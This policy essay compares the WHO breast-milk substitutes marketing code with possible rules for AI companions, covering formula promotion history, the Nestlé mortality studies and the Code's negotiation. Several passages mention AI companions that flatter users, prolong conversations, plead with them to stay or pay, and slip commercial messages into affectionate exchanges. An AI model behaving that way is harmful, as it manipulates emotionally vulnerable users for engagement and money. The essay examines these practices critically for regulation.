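# Lessons from the breast-milk substitutes code for governing the promotion of AI companions and persuasive AI products

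## Marketing codes and the AI products in question

In May 1981 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (the Code). The Code sets rules for how companies may promote infant formula and other foods that replace breast milk. Governments, campaigners and manufacturers have argued over it for more than four decades.

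AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. The first enforceable rules for them date from 2025, so they have little track record. The breast-milk substitutes code has a long track record, most of which concerns what happens after the text is agreed: whether states turn it into law, who monitors the firms, and how the firms respond.

### Rules on promotion

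A marketing code limits how a seller may promote a product but leaves the product on sale. Promotion here means anything a seller does to encourage use, including advertising, samples, gifts, sponsorship and direct contact with customers. Richter (2002), in *Codes in Context*, a study of the formula industry, stresses that nothing in the Code forbids anyone to sell formula. In the Code's preamble, WHO's member states accepted that formula has a "legitimate market" among mothers who do not breastfeed, or do so only in part. A shop that follows the Code can stock formula and keep its price low all year round, but it cannot offer a discount coupon, build a special display or give away a tin. WHO's *The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (2017), a guide for the general public, says that families should be able to get substitutes when they need them and that nobody should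 promote them.

A safety standard covers a product's contents, and on those the Code defers to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food-standards body run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. A company that advertised formula on television would breach the Code even if the formula met every Codex standard. Member states reasoned that ordinary marketing is unsuitable for formula, however well made, because infants are so vulnerable in their first months and unnecessary or improper use of formula is so risky.

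Whether the Code covers a product also depends on how the product is marketed. A breast-milk substitute is any food that a firm markets or presents as a partial or total replacement for breast milk, whether or not it suits that purpose. Torbjørn Mork, the Norwegian health official who presented the draft to the Assembly, explained that makers of foods such as juice, cereal and cow's milk could advertise them freely so long as they did not promote them as replacements for breast milk.

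### WHO's three legal instruments

A code of this kind also differs from a treaty, which binds the states that join it. The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the World Health Assembly three instruments, only two of which create binding rules.

A convention is a treaty and is, in form, the strongest instrument the Assembly can adopt. It can cover any matter within WHO's competence, requires a two-thirds vote, and binds each state that accepts it. States have eighteen months to act on a convention and must give their reasons if they do not accept it in that time. The Assembly has seldom adopted one. Burci and Nannini, in *The Office of the Legal Counsel of the World Health Organization*, counted only one by about 2016, the tobacco treaty of 2003. The Assembly has since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, in 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations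 (2005)*).

A regulation reverses the default. It comes into force for every member state except those that reject it, or enter reservations, within a set period. In exchange for this reach, the founders of WHO confined regulations to five subjects:

- quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease
- the naming of diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
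- the safety, purity and potency of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those same products

The International Health Regulations, on the spread of disease, are the best-known example. The last of the five subjects might have allowed a regulation on formula. When the Assembly asked for a draft code in 1980, it told WHO's Director-General to set out the legal implications of adopting the code as a regulation or as a recommendation.

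The Assembly chose to adopt the Code as a recommendation, and only one state voted against it. Article 23 of WHO's constitution lets the Assembly make recommendations on any matter within the organization's competence. These recommendations are not binding, and a member state's only firm duty is to report each year on what it has done about them.

Beyond that, states are under pressure to implement the Code but are not legally required to. The Assembly's 1981 resolution urged them to translate it into "national legislation, regulations or other suitable measures", and Article 11 of the Code lets each government act as suits its own social and legislative framework. A government could read those words as permission to adopt something much weaker than a statute.

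Supporters of the Code sometimes describe it as more binding than it is. Richter writes that the Assembly "required" governments to legislate, but the resolution only "urges" them to do so. WHO, in its 2017 guide, tells manufacturers that they "must comply" even where a government has passed no law, but the Code says they "should regard themselves as responsible" for monitoring their marketing. S. Shubber was more careful in a 1985 article on the Code. *What Is The International Code*, an introduction by the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), the alliance of campaign groups that monitors the Code, quotes his view that the Assembly's recommendations "carry moral or political weight". That seems right, because a formula company that ignores the Code breaks the law only where national authorities have made its rules into law.

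### Who writes the rules

The word "code" causes some confusion because companies also write codes of conduct for themselves. Richter sorts rules for business by who sets them. In public regulation, parliaments and government authorities write the rules and usually provide for monitoring and enforcement. Co-regulation is an arrangement between business and at least one other party, such as a government, trade union or campaign group. In self-regulation, a firm or trade association writes its own rules and promises to keep them.

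*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares existing examples of public regulation, co-regulation and self-regulation of chatbots. Public regulation includes the statutes on companion chatbots that New York and California have passed. Co-regulation includes Australia's industry code for online services, which a government regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, administers under the Online Safety Act of 2021. Self-regulation includes the measures that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published for sensitive conversations and for predicting users' ages, as well as its revisions to the document that describes how its models should behave.

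Richter thinks government participation matters most in co-regulation, because only a government can attach legal penalties to a broken promise. Without a government, the main sanction is bad publicity. She doubts that self-regulation should be called regulation at all, and she objects to the word "voluntary" because a firm may resist a code fiercely, give in under public pressure, and then take credit for its goodwill.

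Richter writes as a critic of the formula industry, and the evidence on chatbots is slightly more favorable to firms. Fraser and colleagues judge OpenAI's measures for dealing with unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots to be "world-leading", and find that Australia's code needs strengthening in this area. They also find that OpenAI's approach provides little accountability or transparency. A company can evidently write a good rule for itself, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the company follows it.

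The Code has features of more than one of these categories. Governments adopted it and are responsible for legislating, but under its articles manufacturers should also monitor their own marketing and campaign groups should report breaches.

### AI companions and persuasive AI products

Fraser and colleagues define companion chatbots as conversational agents "designed for sustained social interaction with users", usually with a lasting persona. Replika, Nomi, Chai and Character.AI are well-known examples. Their makers adapt a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce human-like language, to keep up one consistent character. The character remembers personal details and expresses affection. Many of the apps offer avatars, and some offer romantic or sexual interaction. According to UNICEF's *Beyond algorithms*, companion apps also start conversations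 themselves and leave voice notes.

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) distinguishes between using AI companions for friendship, sexual connection and mourning, and calls the business behind all of them "affection as a service". *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) acknowledges that many users report benefits, above all feeling less lonely. It also argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only while someone is using a companion, so no one could have identified that person as vulnerable at the start.

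*AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, includes marketing in its definition of companion chatbots. These are chatbots "designed and marketed specifically" to offer emotional support or social interaction. The commission contrasts them with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers build for a broad range of tasks.

That contrast does not fit neatly with how people use these products. Someone may open ChatGPT for help with an essay and months later be telling it things they tell nobody else. Fraser and colleagues describe this path as common, with users starting for a practical purpose and only later embracing the relationship. According to survey figures that JCOTS cites, 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and in a British survey about a third of respondents had turned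 to AI for emotional support within the past year. Neither figure is limited to products marketed as companions. The products are also becoming more alike, as developers add live voice and video calls, once typical of companion apps, to mainstream chatbots. Some of the most serious cases involve general assistants. Adam Raine, a teenager in acute distress, died after long exchanges with ChatGPT.

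JCOTS concludes that, for policy, it is "not meaningful" to separate AI companions from chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features that both share. The argument about risk is strong, but a definition based on use may cover almost every chatbot on the market. A definition based on design or marketing, however, leaves out an assistant that a user has come to confide in. The Code's drafters defined foods by design or marketing, so a mother's decision to give her baby cow's milk does not bring the dairy's advertising under the rules. For chatbots, the wider definition is a more useful starting point, under which an AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship with its user.

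The term "persuasive AI product" has no comparable basis in law. It means an AI system whose conversation serves to change what people buy, believe or do, including how long they keep using it. A sales chatbot with little or no personality is a persuasive product but not a companion, while a companion that pleads with its user to stay, or to pay for an upgrade, is both. Engagement design refers to product features that make people use a service longer or more often. JCOTS lists flattery and the prolonging of conversations among the features that worry researchers.

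A firm can advertise a companion, and it can also use the companion to advertise. Figueroa is concerned with the second practice, in which the companion delivers a commercial message in the middle of an affectionate exchange and in the same voice. The sums users spend can be large. In one case he cites, a man spent $10,000 inside an app that gave him a virtual girlfriend.

### The reason for the comparison

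Formula and AI companions are very different products, but they can be compared by how firms sell them, to whom, and what they may replace. Formula companies promoted their product to mothers of newborns, and Richter describes how they played on women's fear of having too little milk. People often take up a companion during a life transition or a period of stress, although Fraser and colleagues warn against the stereotype of the lonely misfit, which the evidence does not support well. For AI in general, UNICEF (2026) estimates from data on ten countries that more than 2 million children ask it for advice about things that worry them. Formula may displace breastfeeding, and companions may displace human relationships. The effect on relationships is much less certain, since companions often supplement friendships and JCOTS finds little evidence so far of cause and effect across whole populations.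 Both markets also cross borders, and large firms have a strong position in them. App stores and social media make companions available in many countries at once, and companies such as Meta and Snap have built chatbots into platforms that people already use. How far these similarities justify the comparison depends on the history.

Nobody appears to have proposed the Code itself as a model for AI. The closest proposal in subject comes from public health. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary, urges lawmakers to treat companions like drugs and medical devices, which take about nine and seven years respectively to reach the American market. It favours keeping minors away from companions and removing addictive features. These remedies regulate the product or access to it, whereas a marketing code would regulate how companies sell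 it. JCOTS concludes from the experience of social media that companies' voluntary commitments did little to reduce harm. Figueroa's proposal is closest to the Code in method, though it is based on consumer law. He would leave companions on the market and prohibit undisclosed promotion inside their conversations.

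## Formula promotion before the Code, up to 1979

Henri Nestlé began selling a baby food made of toasted flour and condensed milk in 1867, and within five years his company reported sales of half a million boxes. By the 1950s most American mothers used formula. The Heritage Foundation's *The Infant Formula Controversy* (1981), a think tank paper opposing the draft Code, gives an estimate of up to 75% for at least part of the baby's first year. Sales in rich countries slowed in the 1960s as birth rates fell and some mothers returned to breastfeeding, and manufacturers looked for growth in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

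In its annual report for 1961, Nestlé attributed rising sales of its Lactogen brand in South Africa to "growing awareness amongst African races" of what young children needed to eat, as quoted in *Mortality from Nestlé's Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018).

### Nurses, hospitals and doctors

Formula companies hired saleswomen, dressed them in white nurses' uniforms and sent them into maternity wards. The trade called them mothercraft nurses, and critics called them milk nurses. The Harvard Crimson's *Profits and Babies* (1978) put the number working for Nestlé at about 5,000. Not all of them had training. They visited hospitals and sometimes villages to promote bottle feeding to mothers, and some earned a commission. Cicely Williams, a British doctor who worked in hospitals across the colonial world, refused to let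 them into hers in Africa. Multinational Monitor's *Corporate Crime & Violence* (1987) quotes her as saying that their business was "to sell milk, not look after the health of the children".

The Heritage Foundation, defending the industry, argued that the nurses provided a service by teaching mothers to prepare formula properly, work that would otherwise fall on overstretched hospital staff. The argument has some merit, since bad preparation was one of the main dangers. But a woman on commission had an incentive to recommend formula to mothers who could have breastfed, and a mother who took her for a nurse had no reason to discount the advice.

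Companies also supplied hospitals and maternity wards with free or cheap formula. Nestlé explained in its annual report for 1969 that hospitals were commercially valuable because more women in developing countries were giving birth in maternity hospitals, "where it is easier to reach mothers", and because the medical staff there could influence what mothers fed their babies. In the Philippines, companies donated both formula and equipment to hospitals. Elsewhere, "milk banks" sold formula to poor families at a reduced price for a limited time, after which the families had to pay the full price, which they could not afford.

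A doctor's recommendation probably carried more weight than any advertisement. Formula companies gave doctors gifts and paid for their travel to conferences or organized the conferences themselves. Leonard Barrion, chief of clinics at a Philippine hospital, told a US Senate subcommittee that health professionals who knew the benefits of breastfeeding often gave in to the companies' "gimmicks".

Advertising to the public presented formula as modern, scientific and prestigious, and sometimes as better than breast milk. Richter lists pictures of healthy-looking babies, on the tins and in promotional material, among the standard methods. Even mothers who could not read the instructions could understand these pictures.

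### From free sample to sick infant

A free tin of formula can end breastfeeding because a mother's milk supply depends on how much her baby suckles. Suckling releases prolactin, the hormone that drives milk production. A newborn full of formula suckles less, so the mother's prolactin falls and she makes less milk. When her baby is still hungry after a breastfeed, she may conclude that she never had enough milk and give more formula. By the time the sample runs out, she may have little milk left and have to buy more formula. The first days after birth matter most for establishing a milk supply, so a sample given on a maternity ward disrupted breastfeeding more than one given a few months later would have.

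To prepare the powder safely, the mother then needs clean water, fuel to boil it and to sterilize the bottles, a way to measure the powder, and the ability to read the label. Science for the People's *Exporting Infant Malnutrition* adds refrigeration to the list and argues that poor women without these things could not use formula properly.

Formula made with dirty water carries bacteria into the infant's gut. The infant develops diarrhea, loses fluid and nutrients, and can die of dehydration. Breast milk supplies antibodies against infection, so a baby who has stopped breastfeeding is also less able to fight it off.

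Diluting formula too much harms babies even when the water is clean. Formula was expensive, and a campaigner's article in The Minneapolis Star (1978) described poor mothers adding extra water to make a tin last longer. Over-diluted formula fills the baby's stomach but contains too little protein and energy. War on Want, a British charity, found a Nigerian mother who was feeding her baby mostly water. Malnutrition weakens a child's resistance to infection, and each bout of diarrhea makes the malnutrition worse.

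It is harder to establish how much promotion contributed to the decline in breastfeeding. In Chile, the share of children who were breastfeeding fell from 90% in 1960 to 10% in 1968, after formula arrived, according to figures from the nutritionist Michael Latham cited by Anttila-Hughes and colleagues. But women were also moving to cities and taking jobs away from home in these years. The Heritage Foundation points to a WHO study of 23,000 mothers, which found no causal link between commercial activity and breastfeeding. However, by the Foundation's own account, the study found that mothers' exposure to substitutes was "extensive" and did not determine the direct effect of advertising, which may still have been large.

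R. G. Hendrickse, a specialist in tropical medicine and an early critic of the industry, warned against blaming advertising for the whole decline in breastfeeding. He named the need to work and "insufficient milk" as important reasons. But free samples can cause insufficient milk, so some mothers who gave that reason may have been describing an effect of promotion.

### How the dispute became international

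Doctors had known for decades that bottle feeding could be dangerous. A 1910 study in Boston found that bottle-fed babies were six times as likely to die in infancy as breastfed ones. In the 1930s Cicely Williams reported rising illness and death among babies whose mothers had given up breastfeeding under the influence of salespeople. In the 1960s Derrick Jelliffe, who directed the Caribbean Food and Nutrition Institute in Jamaica, named the problem "commerciogenic malnutrition", meaning malnutrition caused by commerce.

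The discussion stayed mostly among health professionals until the 1970s. In 1972 the Protein Advisory Group, a United Nations body on nutrition, said breastfeeding was best wherever possible but asked governments to make adequate substitutes available. It counted the formula industry among those that should work together on infant malnutrition.

The public campaign began in August 1973, when the British magazine *New Internationalist* interviewed Hendrickse and another child health expert, David Morley. They described a shift away from breastfeeding and criticized the companies' sales methods. The tone was moderate. The magazine's *Baby food action editorial* (1973) called the methods "disastrous and dishonest" in conditions of poverty, but conceded that research on artificial feeding in poor countries was "recent and incomplete" and that companies needed time to respond to it.

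In March 1974 War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a blunter pamphlet by the journalist Mike Muller. He argued that babies in poor countries were dying because their mothers fed them Western formula from bottles, and that multinational companies encouraged the practice. *Global debate*, a scholarly account, describes how the accusation became less qualified as it spread. The 1973 article accepted that bottle feeding was sometimes appropriate, but Muller gave less space to such cases. The Third World Working Group, a Swiss organization, then translated his pamphlet into German, left out the qualifications and changed the title to *Nestlé Kills Babies*.

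Nestlé sued the Swiss group for libel. During the case, which lasted two years, it dropped its complaint about three of the booklet's statements, which Baby Milk Action's *Publications cited and further background information* lists:

- Nestlé and other companies had behaved unethically and immorally.
- Nestlé's selling practices had killed or permanently injured thousands of infants.
- Sales staff in developing countries were disguised as nurses.

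Nestlé never won a ruling against the most important accusations because it dropped its complaints about them, though doing so was not an admission that they were true. It won on what remained, but the court imposed only a small fine on the activists, and the judge warned Nestlé to reconsider its marketing. By then, the trial had given a small charity's pamphlet two years of publicity.

In 1975, while the case was still running, manufacturers met in Zurich and formed the International Council of Infant Food Industries, which wrote a code of ethics. Its members acknowledged that breastfeeding was preferable and promised clearer instructions and warnings about the need for safe water. They kept their mothercraft nurses but set rules for them. By 1981, Nestlé and the American company Bristol-Myers had stopped using the nurses. The Heritage Foundation took these changes as proof that self-regulation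 worked. The timing fits Richter's view better, since the industry code came only after *The Baby Killer* and the lawsuit.

The campaign reached the United States largely through *Bottle Babies*, a film that church and activist groups showed around the country. Peter Krieg, an independent filmmaker, went to Kenya in 1975 and made the film, which some participants later attacked as distorted. On 4 July 1977 activists in Minneapolis launched the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT) and called for a boycott of all Nestlé products sold in the United States. Its supporters included the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the farm workers' leader Cesar Chavez, the pediatrician Benjamin Spock and the National Council of Churches. The boycott continued, with one interruption, for decades.

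On 23 May 1978 Senator Edward Kennedy chaired a Senate hearing on the promotion and use of formula in developing countries. He asked Oswaldo Ballarin, the president of Nestlé Brazil, whether anyone could safely use a product that required clean water, sanitation, money and literacy in places that had none of them. Ballarin denied that the company was responsible for what happened when mothers mixed its formula with unclean water.

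Baby Milk Action's *US Senate Hearings, Infant formula in Developing countries, 23rd May 1978* recounts the testimony of Natividad Clavano, a Philippine pediatrician whose hospital had begun keeping mothers and newborns together. The breastfeeding rate rose to 81%, and infant mortality at the hospital fell to about a third of the national rate. A single hospital is not directly comparable to a whole country, but her evidence suggested that ward routines could change how mothers fed their babies. The hearing helped bring the issue before WHO and UNICEF, which called governments, companies and campaigners to a meeting in Geneva in October 1979.

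### Estimates of the death toll

Jelliffe told the Senate hearing that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year. Stephen Joseph of USAID, the American aid agency, put the figure at up to 1 million. Neither man had a study that separated the effect of formula from the other causes of infant death in poor countries.

Anttila-Hughes and colleagues tried to supply one. They published a first estimate in 2018 and a substantially different one in 2023, and a 2025 revision left the main results unchanged. They dated formula's arrival from Nestlé's annual reports, which show the countries where the company sold formula each year from 1966. They took births and deaths from the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which women list all the children they have had and the age at which any died. The 2023 sample has just over 2.6 million births in 38 countries. Nestlé entered 18 of these countries during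 the period, and the other 20 serve as a comparison.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares siblings. Take a mother who had one child before Nestlé entered her country and another child afterwards. The researchers look at whether the later child was more likely to die in infancy, and subtract the change between siblings over the same years in countries that Nestlé had not entered. In simplified notation, the model for each child is

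*m* = β*N* + α + γ + φ + ε

where *m* records whether the child died by the age of twelve months, and *N* is 1 if the child was born in the five years after Nestlé's entry and 0 otherwise. The term α removes everything that stays the same for one mother, such as where she lives, γ removes what is common to all children born in the same year, and φ allows for sex and birth order. What remains is random error, ε. The researchers want β, the change in the risk of death that goes with Nestlé's arrival.

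They estimated the change in infant mortality after Nestlé's entry separately for households with clean and unclean water. In households that used unclean sources, such as rivers, unprotected wells and water from tanker trucks, mortality rose by 19.4 deaths per thousand births, or 27%. In households with clean water, the estimated increase was 3.6 per thousand, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among households with unclean water, the increase was large and clear for mothers with no more than primary schooling. For better-educated mothers, it was about half the size and could have been due to chance.

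In 1981 there were 53.8 million births in the poorer countries where Nestlé sold formula, roughly a fifth of them in households with unclean water. The researchers multiplied that fifth by the rate of 19.4 deaths per thousand births, which gives about 212,000 deaths (95% confidence interval 114,000 to 310,000). They estimate 10.9 million deaths from 1960 to 2015, by drawing straight lines between figures for a few separate years.

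Jelliffe's figure of 10 million deaths a year cannot be right, because it would amount to nearly a fifth of all those births, and only about 7% of the infants in the study's samples died from any cause. The figure of 1 million is closer. Nestlé had about 40% of the world market at the time, so its share of 1 million deaths would be 400,000, which is roughly double the new estimate of 212,000 and above the top of the confidence interval. Some of those 212,000 deaths may also be due to other companies' formula, since other companies often entered a country at the same time as Nestlé. Formula probably did kill very large numbers of infants, though fewer than the campaigners claimed.

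### What the clean-water result means

Formula could have killed infants by depriving them of breast milk or by exposing them to dirty water. Loss of breast milk should have raised mortality in every kind of household, but Anttila-Hughes and colleagues found a clear increase only where the water was unclean. They therefore conclude that contamination caused most of the deaths.

The Skeptical OB's *Finally data on lives saved each year by breastfeeding* (2018), a post on a blog critical of breastfeeding advocacy, draws the stronger conclusion that "Breastfeeding doesn’t save lives; clean water saves lives." This does not follow, because a baby who only breastfeeds drinks no water. In a household with a dirty well, breastfeeding protected the baby and formula removed that protection. The post also compares the 2018 estimate of deaths with WHO's figure of about 800,000 lives that breastfeeding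 could save each year, but WHO's figure is for near-universal breastfeeding worldwide, while the 2018 estimate is for the arrival of one company's formula.

The result for households with clean water is also less certain than "no effect" suggests. Broken down by year, the estimates show a fall in mortality in the year of Nestlé's entry and statistically significant rises of 10 or 11 deaths per thousand in the second, third and fifth years after it. The average is compatible with anything from no effect to about 8 extra deaths per thousand. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues warn that they measured only deaths, and that formula may have made infants in these households ill without killing them.

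### Criticisms of the study

Chuck Dinerstein, a physician at the American Council on Science and Health, attacked the first version within weeks in *A 40-Year Controversy* (2018). He objected that the researchers knew only that Nestlé was selling formula somewhere in the country, not which mothers had used it or how they had prepared it. He called the result "advocacy disguised by mathematical technique".

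The researchers accept this fact but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Their estimate averages over all households, including the many that never bought formula, so the effect on babies who drank it must have been larger. They also compared feeding practices in 103 countries. Where Nestlé was present, the share of babies under two months old who received formula or other milks alongside breast milk was 5.7 percentage points higher, and the share who received no breast milk was 1.6 points higher.

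If Nestlé's entry had increased formula use by only the seven or eight percentage points in that comparison, 19.4 extra deaths per thousand births would mean one death for every four babies newly given formula. This seems too high even with dirty water. The feeding data start in 1998 and record only what babies were being fed when surveyed. They miss babies who had formula at another age, so the true increase in use may have been much greater. In a separate plausibility check, the researchers assumed that 63% of infants received formula and estimated 15 to 28 extra deaths per thousand, but the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

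The evidence suggests that Nestlé did not choose to enter countries where infant mortality was about to rise for other reasons. In sixty years of annual reports, the researchers found that the company explained its expansion by population and income, never by health. Across 171 countries, population and income predicted Nestlé's entry, but infant mortality did not. In the three years before entry, infant mortality followed the same trend in the countries Nestlé was about to enter as in the others. Any other cause of the rise would also have had to affect households with unclean water while largely sparing their neighbors.

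The surveys recorded a household's water source on the day of the interview, sometimes years after the births. Few households switched sources, and the researchers calculate that correcting for those that did would lower the clean-water estimate only from 3.6 to 2.9.

The death toll is less certain than the finding that mortality rose. In the 2018 version, Anttila-Hughes and colleagues estimated 9.4 extra deaths per thousand births and about 66,000 deaths in 1981. The upper limit of that estimate, some 106,000 deaths, is below the lower limit of the later one. The 2018 version counted only households that drank surface water, and it used a different set of countries and a different statistical model. Reasonable choices of method can therefore triple the result, so the published confidence interval understates the uncertainty. The 1981 figure also relies on data from countries that Nestlé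 entered at other times. Twelve of the 18 entries came after 1981, and the increase in mortality was smaller for entries after 1984, at 12.4 deaths per thousand births.

For a code on marketing, the study's most important limitation is that it could not measure marketing. The data show when Nestlé entered a country, but not how many nurses the company sent to the wards or how many samples it gave away. The 212,000 deaths include babies whose mothers would have bought formula without any promotion, and the data cannot separate them from babies whose mothers started with a free sample.

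## The negotiation of the Code, 1979 to 1981, and what it says

About 150 people attended the WHO and UNICEF meeting on infant feeding in Geneva from 9 to 12 October 1979. Representatives came from eighteen governments, including the United States, Britain, India, the Philippines and Papua New Guinea. Campaign groups and the companies they opposed also took part. *Formulating Customary International Law* (Del Ponte, 1982), a law review article on the Code, lists executives from Nestlé, from the American firms Abbott, Bristol-Myers, Wyeth and Gerber, and from Dutch, Danish and Japanese manufacturers.

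Between 1970 and 1974, UN bodies brought pediatricians and manufacturers together in Bogotá, Paris, New York and Singapore, but the talks produced little. They lapsed because nobody had a way to enforce an agreement and the participants could not agree on whether self-regulation worked. In 1974 the World Health Assembly asked governments to review how companies promoted baby food and to adopt advertising codes and laws where necessary, and it made a similar request in 1978.

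Marketing was one of five subjects on the agenda in October 1979, along with breastfeeding, weaning foods, training and information, and the health and social position of women. The participants reached their conclusions by consensus and called for an international code on the marketing of breast-milk substitutes, which exporting and importing countries should both support and every manufacturer should observe. According to the Heritage Foundation, they also recommended banning free samples, the promotion of substitutes and feeding bottles to the general public, and any promotion suggesting that a product was better than breast milk. The manufacturers hailed the meeting as a landmark in the fight against malnutrition, according to EBSCO's reference article *World Health Organization Adopts a Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes*.

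This early agreement mattered because WHO and UNICEF then tried to keep what the meeting had agreed as the minimum content of later drafts. By joining the consensus, the manufacturers had conceded much of the argument about advertising to the public before the Assembly asked for a code. Negotiators still had to settle how detailed the rules would be, which countries they would apply to and whether they would be binding. Manufacturers wanted broad guidelines, while campaigners wanted specific rules that applied in rich countries as well as poor ones.

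### Four drafts and the choice of a recommendation

WHO and UNICEF began drafting before they had a formal mandate, and held consultations in February and March 1980. The Assembly gave the mandate on 23 May, when it unanimously asked WHO's Director-General to prepare a code in consultation with member states and everyone else concerned. Its resolution also settled several principles in advance: each country should regulate the advertising of infant foods by law or by other measures that suited it, information on feeding should come from the health care system, and labels should make clear to the public that breast milk is superior. More meetings followed in August and September, and WHO sent successive drafts for comment to governments and to participants in the Geneva meeting.

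In December 1980 the Director-General presented the text in two versions, a regulation and a recommendation. Del Ponte compares their preambles. In the regulation, the member states "have agreed as follows", while in the recommendation they agree on articles that are "recommended as a basis for action".

WHO's Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's decisions, reviewed the fourth draft in January 1981. No member objected to the content or to the need for a code. Several considered amendments to make the text stronger and more precise, but decided against them because late changes might have delayed adoption, and they thought the situation in developing countries was urgent. They accepted that the Assembly might soon have to revise the Code in the light of experience.

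The Board did disagree about the Code's form. Some members preferred a binding regulation. The United States had maintained throughout the talks that it would not support a binding code. Torbjørn Mork, who presented the draft to the Assembly, said the Board had agreed that the "moral force" of a unanimous recommendation could persuade governments more effectively than a regulation with only partial support. On 28 January the Board unanimously endorsed the draft and proposed that the Assembly adopt it as a recommendation.

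The members who wanted a tougher code therefore gave up stronger wording and binding force in exchange for speed and unanimity. They got the speed but not the unanimity, because the United States voted against the recommendation too. Del Ponte cites a member of Congress who said that American negotiators had at one point promised not to oppose a voluntary code.

A regulation might not have achieved much more. States that disliked it could have opted out, and the most willing states could pass laws under a recommendation too. A regulation would probably have made the most difference in states that had no objection to the Code but never passed a law, because it would have bound them by default.

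A recommendation can still become binding indirectly through customary international law, the rules that states follow widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires them to. Del Ponte argued that the Code could become such a rule if enough governments, especially those most affected, put it into practice. That belief is hard to establish because a government that legislates on WHO's advice need not think it has a legal duty to do so. According to *The Implementation Process of the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1984), a survey in a Syracuse law journal, the Code had "definitely not reached this status" three years after its adoption.

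### Lobbying against the draft

The manufacturers' association, the International Council of Infant Food Industries, hired Stanislaus Flache, a former assistant director-general of WHO, as its secretary general. His role became public in 1980, after someone leaked two internal Nestlé documents to INFACT, the American group that had launched the boycott, and the press published them. According to *Codes of conduct for transnational corporations* (Sikkink, 1986), the documents outlined a plan for Flache to lead the lobbying of top WHO officials and for the companies to rely on "third party rebuttals" of the activists' case.

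One sympathetic third party was Ernest Lefever, who ran the Ethics and Public Policy Center at Georgetown University. Nestlé and other manufacturers helped fund the center when they found that he shared their view. They also circulated a *Fortune* article that called boycott supporters "Marxists marching under the banner of Christ". In 1981 President Reagan nominated Lefever to be assistant secretary of state for human rights. During the confirmation process, it emerged that the center had received $35,000 from Nestlé. Lefever denied any conflict of interest. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 13 to 4 against him, partly because of the money, and he withdrew.

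The three American manufacturers lobbied their own government together. In March 1981 Abbott, Bristol-Myers and American Home Products, the owner of Wyeth, said in a joint statement that the draft would "virtually eliminate legitimate competition and promotion", even to doctors. In April they put their objections to a panel of ten government agencies that was preparing the American position, according to Multinational Monitor's *Infant Formula Manufacturers Urge Rejection of U.N. Code* (1981). The Grocery Manufacturers of America joined the lobbying because it feared that the ban on advertising would spread to all baby food.

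According to Time's *The Battle of the Bottle*, American officials at first found the guidelines acceptable. After the lobbying, an interagency task force recommended that the United States quietly abstain. Days before the vote, the White House ordered the delegation to vote no.

### The vote of 21 May 1981

The Assembly adopted the Code by 118 votes to 1. Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstained (WHO, *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*, 1981). Several countries with large formula manufacturers voted in favor. The British government told Parliament in June that it had fully supported the Code throughout eighteen months of discussions (Hansard, 1981).

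Two senior officials at the aid agency USAID called their government's vote unconscionable and resigned in protest. They were Stephen Joseph, a pediatrician and the agency's highest-ranking health professional, and Eugene Babb, a nutritionist and deputy assistant administrator. On 16 June the House of Representatives passed a resolution, by 301 votes to 100, that expressed dismay at the US vote and urged American manufacturers to follow the Code anyway (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 69*, 1981).

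The American vote seems to have done little to discourage other governments. According to the Syracuse survey, the vote encouraged a movement for legislation in India. The United States endorsed the Code in 1994, under President Clinton, when it supported a later Assembly resolution.

### The opponents' case

American officials objected above all to the ban on advertising. John Bolton, then general counsel of USAID, told a House hearing that he knew of no other international agreement the United States had joined that contained such sweeping restrictions in the area of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, said the administration could not adopt the ban at home "and we couldn't recommend it for anyone else".

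Supporters had an answer to the first half of that statement: the Code leaves each government to act within its own legal framework, so a yes vote would not have obliged the United States to ban anything. *Vote yes on infant-food code* (1981), a Christian Science Monitor editorial published the day before the vote, argued that the country would lose nothing by voting in favor and pointed out that the American government and the formula companies had helped to draft the text. Abrams's other point is harder to dismiss, because a government can reasonably hesitate to recommend a restriction abroad that it believes would be unconstitutional at home.

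Critics also thought that a health organization should not regulate commerce. Richard Schweiker, the secretary of health and human services, said that WHO should not become "an international Federal Trade Commission", a reference to the American agency that polices advertising. Sam Ervin, a former senator, called the Code a "totalitarian document" and a dangerous precedent. Reagan's officials worried that medicines and other products of multinational companies would be regulated next. The Heritage Foundation reported concern in industry and government that the Code would eventually become binding policy.

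Some objections concerned health. The companies argued that formula was safer than the herbal teas and home remedies that mothers in poor countries had traditionally used in place of breast milk. Abrams warned that the Code could make formula so hard to obtain that "the health of children may actually suffer". But the Code leaves formula on sale, so it would reduce supply only if companies chose to leave a market they could not advertise in. They had little reason to do so, since their own research, according to EBSCO, indicated that the ban would not reduce sales or slow the market's growth. That finding also counts against the campaigners' belief that promotion did much to create demand.

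The administration also pointed out that no large study had clearly linked the promotion of formula to the decline in breastfeeding, which was a fair description of the evidence in 1981. The Assembly acted on the documented dangers of misusing formula and on a plausible account of how promotion led mothers to use it.

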